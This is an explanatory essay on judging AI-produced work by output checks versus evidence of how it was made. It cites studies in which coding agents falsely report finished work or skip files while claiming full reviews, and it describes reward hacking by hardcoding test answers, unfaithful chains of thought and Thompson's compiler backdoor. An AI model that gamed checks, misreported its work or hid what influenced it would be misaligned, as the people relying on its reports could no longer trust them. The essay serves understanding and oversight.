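# Trusting a process versus trusting an output when judging AI-produced work

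## Two grounds for trusting work made by an AI

AI systems now write computer programs, mathematical proofs and research papers that people have to accept or reject, often without having watched any of the work. They can base that decision on two grounds, output checks and process evidence. An output check tests the finished work alone, for example by running a program's tests, checking a proof or reading a paper. Process evidence is any information about how the work was made, whether the AI system supplies it or something else records it. People easily confuse the two because an AI system tends to deliver both together as text.

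Suppose a shop asks an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own, for a small program that calculates postage from a parcel's weight and destination. The agent returns a program that passes its 40 tests, along with a page of reasoning and a log of the session. Each test gives the program one parcel and compares its price with the correct one, so the tests show whether the program is right about those 40 parcels, but not whether it is right about any others. The page of reasoning can help explain why the program is written as it is, for instance why it rounds weights up. The shop can check the log to see what happened in the session, including whether the agent ran the tests on the final version and whether it changed any of them.

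This program could pass its tests by containing only a table of the 40 expected prices. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. Anyone who opened the file would notice the table, and opening the file is also an output check, though it takes more work. Every check has a miss rate, the chance that wrong work passes it. The 40 tests miss any fault that doesn't affect one of the 40 parcels, so passing them makes it more likely, but not certain, that the program is correct. The miss rate is close to zero for a formal proof, which is written so that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this, a programming language and proof checker that almost never accepts an invalid step.

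### The maker's account, the record and the track record

The page of reasoning is the maker's own account of its work, and so is the closing message in which an agent sums up what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37.24%. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables but wrongly reported that they would now exist in time. It looked again only after the user restarted the server and met the same errors. It then found that its routine discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. Of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them,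 69.3% overstated success.

A trace log records what an AI system did while working, including its commands, the results its tools returned, the versions of its code and its messages. Its value as evidence depends on what writes it. Normally the software around the model writes the log as events happen, so a false statement in the model's closing message doesn't change the list of commands. A diary that the agent keeps in its own file is part of the maker's account, even if it looks like a log.

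A reader who has the log can check a report's claims against it. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that the log contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both trial cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In the postage example, this would mean 40 real passes by a program that the shop never received. The log contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that such admissions deserve more trust than claims of success.

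Logs can also show that suspicion of the maker is unfounded. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the agent had run the test suite before its final message in all 288 steps. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) likewise found that agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. These agents worked on small repositories with one-line instructions, which may be part of the reason. Even when the average rate of false reports is high, a particular report may be true, and the log allows a recipient to tell.

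A provenance record contains less detail than a log. It is data attached to a piece of work that gives its maker, its date and the session it came from. It can establish which model wrote the postage program and when, but not, by itself, how carefully the model worked.

Without a log, a reader may have to rely on the maker's track record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review jobs, such as a security audit, that required the agent to go through a set of files. They then checked the transcripts to see whether at least one distinctive line of each file had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled in this way in 36 of its 61 incomplete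 reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 75 of 78. Someone who receives only the review from one of these models has reason to discount it according to that model's record.

The discount also has to account for the right fault. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only about 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%, so the first figure alone makes its record look better than it is. A track record is also an average over past work, and it is much less informative once the developer replaces the model. Someone has to compile it by checking earlier work, so it is hard to get in fields where checking is hard.

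In these reviews, how an agent did the job predicted the quality of the result. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

### Where the page of reasoning comes from

A chain of thought, also called "stated reasoning" or "visible reasoning", is the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. Most language models will produce one if asked to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote on his blog in 2026 that the industry has made these traces sound exotic, when they are ordinary text that the model writes in a scratchpad before its final answer.

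The shop may not get to read that text. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, though on many recent models they have to request it. According to the equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also provides only a summary. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, show the full text. With the large commercial models, information can be lost between the model's internal computation and its chain of thought, and again between the chain of thought and the summary, so findings about the raw text may not hold for the summary a customer sees.

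The text can still be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row internally, so a longer series must pass through the written text. They grant that other relevant reasoning may not appear there. But they are interested in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and other traces, and an incomplete text can serve that purpose well. For example, if a model writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, an observer can tell what it is doing even if the rest of its reasoning is missing.

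### Correct, valid, legible, faithful

Readers of a worked solution tend to confuse four properties: correctness, validity, legibility and faithfulness. Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the correct answer is 30 cm. The reasoning is valid if each step follows from the previous ones. Its legibility is how easily a person can read and follow it, and its faithfulness is how far it gives the factors and steps that actually produced the answer.

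Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness more exactly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A faithful account can leave out most of the internal computation, but it must name everything that made a causal difference and correctly describe how those things led to the answer. They also suggest a rough test for single steps, in which a statement counts as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when the statement is replaced with its opposite. They list sound logic as a desirable property too, but concede that a faithful account can contain bad logic, since the model may really have reasoned badly.

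A model can reach a correct answer even when its written reasoning is invalid. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It calculates the hypotenuse as 16, never retracts this, and a few lines later adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other sides. The written steps lead to 33, but the model reaches the correct answer, 30, through a correction it didn't write down. A model can also reach a wrong answer through valid reasoning. If it misreads the 5 as a 9, it can correctly calculate 81 + 144 = 225, a hypotenuse of 15, and a perimeter of 36.

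Suppose someone plants a false line in the question: "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If a model copies the 32 and presents it as the result of its own addition, its account is unfaithful. If it instead says it took the 32 from the question, its account is faithful, even though the answer is just as wrong and the reasoning just as poor. An account can also be unfaithful when the answer is right and the reasoning it describes is valid. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it got the result, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which was readable and valid as arithmetic but didn't match what the model had done. Strictly speaking, this was an explanation after the fact and not a chain of thought.

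Even flawless working is illegible to a reader who does not know the language it is written in. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score such a text zero for legibility, but it can still earn full marks for coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. They also note that a legible text may be confused or uninformative about the final answer. When they tested five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly, legibility scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100%. Because almost every text is legible, legibility is of little use for telling good work from bad.

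The other properties do not reliably occur together either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across data sets and models, so a shop that has checked that the postage program is correct has learned little about whether the page of reasoning is faithful. Readers also can't always tell how important a legible step is. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) show that two nearly identical sentences of self-checking can differ entirely in their effect on the answer. Faithfulness and legibility do have some connection, since *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports slightly more readable reasoning from models trained for faithfulness.

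Even researchers often substitute one property for another. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation.

How a recipient can check an AI's reasoning depends on whether it serves as an argument or as testimony. If the reasoning on the page is that weights must be rounded up because the carrier's tariff requires it, the shop can look up the tariff. This is an argument, so it needs only to be valid and have true premises, whether or not the tariff influenced the model. If the agent reports that it tried parcels above 30 kg and found no fault, the shop is relying on testimony, which it can't confirm by rereading the page but might be able to confirm from the log.

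### Ought's spectrum

The contrast between process and outcome entered the debate about AI as a question of how to build systems. In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation developing an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for good final results. They assemble a process-based system from steps that people understand, and supervise each step directly. The corresponding kinds of training are outcome supervision, which rewards the final result, and process supervision, which rewards the individual steps.

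They expected most real systems to fall between purely outcome-based and purely process-based designs. For answering questions, a purely outcome-based design is a single network that learns to turn questions into answers. A process-based design has separate networks for writing search queries, picking out relevant extracts and summarising them, and each learns from human examples or feedback on its own task. WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, is in between because it keeps the division into steps but learns whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers.

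Ought gave two arguments for trusting the process. The first was that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can train a system on the results of thirty-year forecasts or long-term policy decisions without waiting for those results. People still trust some work before they can see its outcome. Ought's example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. The second argument was that outcome measures get gamed. Any measure captures what seems good, which only approximates what is good, and for a capable enough system that aims at high scores, corrupting the measurement will eventually be easier than doing the work. Ought did not think process-based systems were sure to win, because end-to-end training almost always improves whichever metric one tracks, and structured systems had largely lost to it in computer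 vision and language processing.

These arguments apply only in part to judging a finished piece of work. The first applies easily, since a recipient who cannot check a thirty-year forecast has to look at how the forecaster arrived at it. The second is harder to apply because a maker can also game process evidence once somebody rewards it, a problem that experiments on rewarding steps have had to deal with. What counts as process also changes. Ought counted a programmer who reasons through each line of code as trusting process, because the programmer does not rely on observed results. But someone who receives the postage program and reads its lines is checking the output, because the code is the finished work and reading it requires no knowledge of how the agent wrote it.

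The essay cites MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples. One of its three networks looks like a model of the game world, but according to the essay, it need not represent the game in a way people can interpret, because training optimised all three networks together for winning. Many reasoning models are trained similarly, with rewards for the final answer and none for the text before it. Their chains of thought resemble the readable steps of a process-based system, but nobody built them to be the steps that produce the answer, and whether they are has to be tested by experiment.

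## When a result can stand on its own: theory

If a check caught every error, anything that passed it would be correct, and knowing how the work was made would add nothing. A lucky guess that passed would deserve as much confidence as a week of careful work that passed. Real checks miss some errors, and the more they miss, the more a recipient can learn from evidence about how the work was made.

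### Screening off

In probability theory, one fact screens off another when, for anyone who knows the first, learning the second adds no information about the matter in question. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery for 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, even after learning that it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

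Yudkowsky treats expert opinion in the same way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see them come to believe it. A person who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist. A person who has the arguments and can follow them has no further use for that inference. In symbols:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

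Suppose a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record each make a surprising statement about rocks. Knowing nothing else, a listener might reasonably give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist's statement is at most slightly more likely to be true.

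With a program or a proof, the check takes the place of the argument, and the maker's log and track record take the place of the expert's standing. The equation then holds exactly if passing the check guarantees correctness, because both sides equal 1. It holds approximately if the check's miss rate is very low.

Yudkowsky adds that the listener must know enough to follow the argument, or it is only impressive noise. Even then, he gives authority a little weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and because judging a step can take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment that people rarely get complete technical arguments, and that what someone presents is often a small part of what convinced them.

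Hanson's point affects good and bad reasoning differently when the reasoning is a model's visible text. A sound argument that the reader can check doesn't need to be faithful, but a bad argument is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky would ignore a speaker's credentials after hearing a weak argument only if the speaker had given the best argument available, including every step that led to the belief. That comes close to assuming the argument is faithful. The model that wrote down a hypotenuse of 16 and still gave the right perimeter had better grounds than its text showed, so a reader who rejected the answer because of the text would have been wrong.

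### The postage program in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth when the check is imperfect. Suppose that 70% of the programs this agent writes for such jobs are right, so the shop starts with a probability of 0.7. Suppose also that right programs always pass the 40 tests, and that wrong programs pass 20% of the time, a miss rate of 0.2. Out of 1,000 such programs, 700 are right and pass, and 60 of the 300 wrong ones pass too. The chance that a program is right, given that it passed, is 700 out of 760, or 0.92. With a miss rate of m, the general formula is:

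P(right | pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × m)

Now suppose the agent optimised against the tests, for example by rewriting the program until all 40 passed. Any faults left would be ones the tests don't expose, so a program that is still wrong is much more likely to pass. If the miss rate rises to 0.6, then 180 wrong programs pass, and the probability that a passing program is correct falls to 700 out of 880, or 0.80. In practice the rewriting would also repair some programs and raise the starting figure above 0.7, but keeping it fixed shows the effect of the miss rate alone.

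The shop can then look at the log. A log counts as clean if it shows that the agent opened the carrier's tariff, left the tests unchanged and ran them on the final version. If 95% of right programs and 50% of wrong ones come with a clean log, a clean log multiplies the odds that the program is right by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A log that isn't clean multiplies them by 0.05/0.50, or 0.1.

| Miss rate of the tests | After a pass | Pass and clean log | Pass and a problem in the log |
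|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99996 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 |

With the weak tests, a clean log raises the shop's confidence that the program is correct from 0.80 to 0.88, most of the way to what the better tests gave without a log. With a miss rate of 0.0001, the same log changes almost nothing. Even if the log shows a problem, the chance that the program is wrong is about 4 in 10,000, so a shop with such a check could skip the log if it cared only about whether the prices are right.

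A problem in the log changes the odds that a program is right much more than a clean log does, because half of all wrong programs come with clean logs while few right programs come with bad ones. These proportions are made up, but a log will be more useful for rejecting work than for accepting it wherever careful work nearly always leaves a clean record and careless work often does too.

The calculation assumes that the log and the tests are independent given whether the program is right or wrong, so wrong programs that pass must have clean logs as often as wrong programs that fail. This could easily be false. If wrong programs mostly pass because the agent tampered with the tests, the log will usually show the tampering, and perhaps only 20% of the wrong programs that pass will have clean logs. A clean log then raises the probability that a passing program is right from 0.80 to 0.95. If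 they mostly pass because the agent misread the tariff in good faith, the log won't show a problem, and 80% of them might have clean logs. A clean log then raises the probability only to 0.82. In both cases 50% of all wrong programs can have clean logs, so a shop that knows only this overall figure can't tell how much a clean log adds to a pass.

A log can also show which miss rate to use. Suppose the shop used 0.2 because it assumed that the agent had never seen the tests, but the log shows that the agent read the test file and rewrote the program eleven times to pass them. The shop should then use 0.6, and its confidence drops from 0.92 to 0.80 although the program and its test results haven't changed. The pass doesn't screen off the process here because the process can produce an incorrect program that passes.

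### How much a run of passes can prove

The miss rates above are single numbers, but random tests miss rare faults far more often than common ones. If a program misprices one parcel in ten, 40 parcels picked at random will all be priced correctly only about 1.5% of the time. If it misprices one in a thousand, they will all be priced correctly about 96% of the time.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the remaining failure rate. If n random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a program that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance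 of passing every test.

For the shop's 40 tests, the limit is 7.5%, so a program that passed them all might still misprice that share of parcels. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the shop would need 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in 100,000 it would need 300,000. A formal proof covers every input without running so many tests, provided that someone can state in formal terms what the program should do.

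The rule comes up often in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment is safe. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. The same question applies to software. If a test checks only that the program returns some price, without comparing it to the tariff, 3,000 passes are very little evidence that the prices are correct.

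The rule also requires that the tests come from the same source as the inputs the program will receive later. If someone wrote the 40 tests by hand, using round weights and domestic addresses, the 7.5% limit does not apply to a parcel of 2.35 kg going to Norway. The limit also stops applying if the shop starts selling abroad. It does not protect against an attacker, who will look for the one input in a million that fails and use it every time.

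Even randomly chosen tests stop being good evidence if the agent sees them before it finishes, since it can then copy the 40 expected prices into a table. The rule therefore applies only if the shop drew the tests independently of the program, which is a fact about how the work was made. A recipient who can draw fresh tests after delivery doesn't need evidence about that process, but someone who has only the maker's own test results needs it before relying on the statistics.

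By the same arithmetic, thirty earlier jobs without a fault show only that the agent's rate of faulty jobs is below about 10%, and only if the shop checked those jobs well and the next job is of the same kind.

### Goldman's reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) gave a well-known philosophical defence of the idea that a belief's standing depends on where it came from. He argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, meaning a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called process reliabilism, counts good reasoning, memory and ordinary perception as sources of justified belief, and excludes guesswork and wishful thinking. A reliable process can still fail sometimes, and justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpses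 it in the distance, because beliefs based on a clear look are true more often.

Goldman rejected the idea that a belief is justified whenever it could not have been false. He imagined Nelson, who believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not have been false, but he isn't justified in holding it.

On Goldman's theory, a recipient can be justified by an output check, by process evidence or by both, depending on how often each leads to error. The belief that matters to the shop is its own belief that the program is right, and running a check is part of how it formed that belief. If the check has a miss rate of 0.0001, the shop has used a very reliable process, even if the agent reached the program by a confused route like Nelson's.

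The theory explains why good reasoning isn't enough. Goldman wrote that reasoning is only conditionally reliable, because it can't be expected to yield truths from false premises. For a belief to count as knowledge, its whole history has to be sound, including where the premises came from. For example, an agent may reason perfectly but start from last year's tariff. A reader who checks only the reasoning will find no fault in it, but a log of the files the agent opened could reveal the problem.

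Goldman also saw a difficulty that philosophers now call the generality problem. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and every particular event belongs to many types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. His process could be classed as perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different error rate. A shop that wants to use its agent's track record has to make the same choice. It could count every program the model has written, only pricing programs, or only pricing programs written with the tests in view. A narrower group contains more relevant cases but fewer of them. Philosophers have proposed several solutions and agreed on none, so any reported success rate for an AI system depends partly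 on how someone grouped its tasks.

Another objection is that a believer may have no evidence that the process behind a belief is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a man with perfectly reliable clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Goldman's theory seems to imply that Norman is justified, which most people find hard to accept. The recipient of AI work is in a similar position if the system is excellent but nobody has measured how often it is right. The system's reliability gives the recipient no reason to act on its work until there is evidence of that reliability.

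### What a good source adds to a correct result

Critics of reliabilism have argued that once a belief is true, its source stops mattering. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out this swamping argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is true, having come from a reliable process doesn't make it more valuable.
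3. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief from an unreliable process.

Linda Zagzebski supported the second premise with a comparison to coffee. If an espresso tastes good, it does not matter whether the machine that made it usually makes good ones, because the value of the result "swamps" the value of the source.

The swamping argument is strong if the belief is assumed to be true, but a recipient can't assume that. The shop knows that the program passed 40 tests, and a reliable source is still a reason to think the program will price other parcels correctly. The swamping argument, like screening off, applies to the shop only to the extent that its tests have already settled whether the program is correct.

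J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis reach a similar conclusion in a reply summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*. If a good source adds nothing to a belief that is already true, they argue, by the same logic it adds nothing to a belief that is already false. Every belief is one or the other, so justification would never have any value, which is hard to believe. Other philosophers dispute this argument. For practical purposes, the puzzle goes away because people need justification while they don't yet know which beliefs are true.

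Goldman and Olsson gave a different answer, which Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues explain in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. On this account, a true belief from a reliable process is worth more because, given four empirical assumptions, it makes further true beliefs from the same process more likely. A reliable espresso machine that stays in the kitchen will probably make a good cup tomorrow, but an unreliable one that happened to make a good cup today probably won't.

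Suppose, in the postage example, that half of the agents the shop might have hired are careful and get a program right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 50% of the time. The chance that a program is right is then 0.7, as before. If a perfect check shows that this program is right, the agent is somewhat more likely to be careful, and the chance that its next program will be right rises to 0.76. If the log also shows that the agent is careful, that chance is 0.90, and if it shows that the agent is careless, 0.50. So a log that can't add anything about this program can still make a large difference to whether the shop should use the agent again.

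Critics have objected that this adds value to the next result, not the present one. That may be a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it isn't one for a shop that plans to order more programs. The benefit depends, however, on having the same model next time.

Process evidence can also help us judge qualities of the present work that the check doesn't measure. The 40 tests measure only prices. A program can get every price right and still send customers' addresses to an outside server or contain code that the shop has no licence to use. A closer output check would find some of these faults. Others lie outside the finished work. If the agent deleted a folder of invoices while writing the program, no inspection of the program will reveal it.

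In research, how a result was produced can change what it means. Suppose a paper reports an effect that would appear by chance only 5% of the time. That is moderately good evidence if the researcher ran one analysis. But if the researcher ran twenty independent analyses and reported only the one that worked, the chance of finding at least one such effect where none exists is about 64%. The paper could be word for word the same in both cases, so checking the text alone could not show which one occurred.

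### Recipients who cannot check

So far the recipient has been able to run a check and understand its result, but many people can't do this for most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layperson who hasn't done the relevant inquiry, isn't competent to do it, can't assess the expert's evidence and perhaps can't even understand it. He argued that this layperson can still rationally believe the expert, because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. In particular, the layperson needs reason to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry.

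Hardwig argued that laypeople who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Asking a second expert about the first only extends the dependence. He also denied that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim doesn't get stronger when a layperson discovers that the expert has evidence for it.

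A Bayesian would disagree with this last point. Learning that a competent expert believes something should raise the probability a layperson assigns to it, and in that sense the expert's belief is evidence. But Hardwig's observation is correct for someone who already has the expert's evidence. That person learns nothing more from hearing that the expert is convinced, which is Yudkowsky's screening off again. The two accounts are compatible because Hardwig is describing people who can't follow the argument and Yudkowsky is describing people who can.

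Hardwig's standard also applies to AI systems. An owner who can't read code can still ask whether the agent did the necessary inquiry, and a log is direct evidence about that. A fluent page of reasoning is weaker evidence than a log, because a layperson who can't assess the reasons can judge only how they sound. The agents that claimed to have reviewed every file but left some unopened would fail Hardwig's standard, however expert their reviews sounded.

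His account needs some adjustment where a machine can do the checking. A person who can't follow a proof can still run Lean on it to see whether it passes, which gives them a strong check on the output without an expert's training. Someone competent still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

### Trusting computations that nobody can follow

Scientists faced a version of this problem with computer simulations before they faced it with language models. A simulation may take too many steps for anyone to go through, and philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a process can be opaque. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in a finite time. Someone with the complete log of an agent's ten-hour session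 may have access to every command and still be unable to survey them.

Julian Newman had argued that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering and that well-built, modular software avoids it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one part from people working on another. They conclude that trust has to come from somewhere other than following the steps. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and they list four kinds of support for thinking that it is:

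- verification, which tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation, which compares its results with the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that stay the same across models built in different ways
- the history of successes and failures with the techniques involved
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which gives some reason to trust the timing. The regional model's figure for how many people would be affected was 5% to 10% higher because it left out the detailed structure of contacts, and this difference is a reason not to rely on either figure.

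Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require a researcher who relies on a method of checking to have reasons for thinking it reliable. This deals with the Norman problem, because it rules out relying on a power whose reliability hasn't been measured. It also fits what a careful recipient of AI work would do, and it doesn't require the maker's steps to be readable.

Their four supports carry over only partly to language models. Validation works much as before, because the shop can compare the program's prices with the carrier's. Verification is harder because it needs a mathematical model that the software is supposed to implement, and nobody has one for how a language model should write a postage program. History counts for less when the same system gets a different kind of task with every request, whereas researchers eventually stop changing a simulation and use it repeatedly for one purpose.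 Robustness depends on using models that differ enough. If three language models learned from much the same text, they may all repeat the same outdated tariff, and their agreement will add little evidence. Unlike a simulation, an agent that can see its tests may also adapt its output to them.

### The regress of checkers

Every check relies on something that someone made. A person or a program wrote the shop's tests, and the tests run on other software that may be wrong. Trusting the output check therefore means trusting the process that produced the checker.

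Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how deep this problem goes. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each new version has to be translated by an older one. His attack used this fact in three steps:

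1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a secret password of his own whenever it compiled that program.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions whenever it compiled that.
3. He compiled this altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and removed his additions from the source.

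After that, anyone could read the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler would still put both additions back when it compiled that code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

That conclusion is too strong if it means that output checks are useless. His attack hides the faulty code from anyone reading the source, but the code is still in the binary. Programmers have since found a way to detect it. They compile the compiler's source with a second, independently written compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the final binary with the suspect one. The method fails only if the second compiler contains a matching attack. So the regress doesn't end, but an attacker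 has to corrupt more and more unrelated things to stay hidden.

The check must be independent, as another case from the literature on reliabilism shows. Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such observations she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She could never have found the gauge wrong, because she had no other source of information about the tank. A shop can be in the same position if one agent writes both the postage program and its tests. If the agent misread the tariff, the program and the tests will contain the same mistake, and a perfect score will show only that they agree.

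The possibility that a checker is broken limits how much confidence any check can give. Suppose a proof checker misses only one wrong proof in 10,000 when it works properly, but has a one in 1,000 chance of having a fault that lets everything through. The overall miss rate is then about 0.0011, eleven times the rate for a working checker. Lowering the working checker's miss rate further would hardly help. The recipient would do better to examine the checker, or to run a second one written by different people. This is a realistic concern, since even Lean's core has had a fault.

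The philosophers discussed above respond to the regress differently. Goldman lets a reliable process justify a belief without further proof that it is reliable. Hardwig requires the chain of authority to end with someone who has the evidence. Durán and Formanek ask for reasons at each stage and admit they can't say where the chain ends.

In practice, people stop checking the checkers once they reach one that is small enough to read, is widely used, and has competing versions to compare against. Process evidence still matters, but it concerns how people made the checker, so they can collect it once and use it for every later proof or program. This works only if whoever produces the work can't alter the checker. If a team lets its agent edit the test runner, it has to go back to examining what the agent did.

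## Experiments that test whether models report what influenced them

A model's reasoning helps a recipient judge how the work was made only if it includes the factors that shaped the answer. Nobody can yet list all of those factors for a large model, so researchers add one themselves, such as a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, they know it influenced the model and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

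### How the hint experiment works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used multiple-choice questions and followed four steps:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the wrong options.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the hint as a factor.

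The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = (cases where the answer moved to the hint and the reasoning mentions it) / (cases where the answer moved to the hint)

Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate. But it covers only one part of faithfulness, whether the reasoning names one particular influence, so "mention rate" describes it better. Suppose a model gets ten questions, each with a hint that a professor thinks the answer is C:

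| Question | Answer without hint | Answer with hint | Reasoning mentions the professor | Case counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | yes | yes |
| 2 | B | C | no | yes |
| 3 | D | D | yes | no |
| 4 | A | C | no | yes |
| 5 | C | C | no | no |
| 6 | B | B | no | no |
| 7 | D | C | yes | yes |
| 8 | A | B | no | no |
| 9 | B | C | no | yes |
| 10 | D | D | no | no |

The answer changed to C in five cases, and the reasoning mentions the professor in two of them, so the mention rate is 40%. Question 3 doesn't count because the answer stayed the same, even though the reasoning discusses the professor's view. Question 5 doesn't count because the model had already chosen C without the hint, so nobody can tell whether the hint made a difference.

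Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the five answers may have changed by chance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint to the correct answer, an experimenter could have attributed all 16 changes to the hint and marked the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning it. In the table, if one of the three answers that changed without the model mentioning the hint did so by chance, the true rate is 2/4, or 50%.

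### The first tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models were common. They biased the prompt, for instance by including worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention it.

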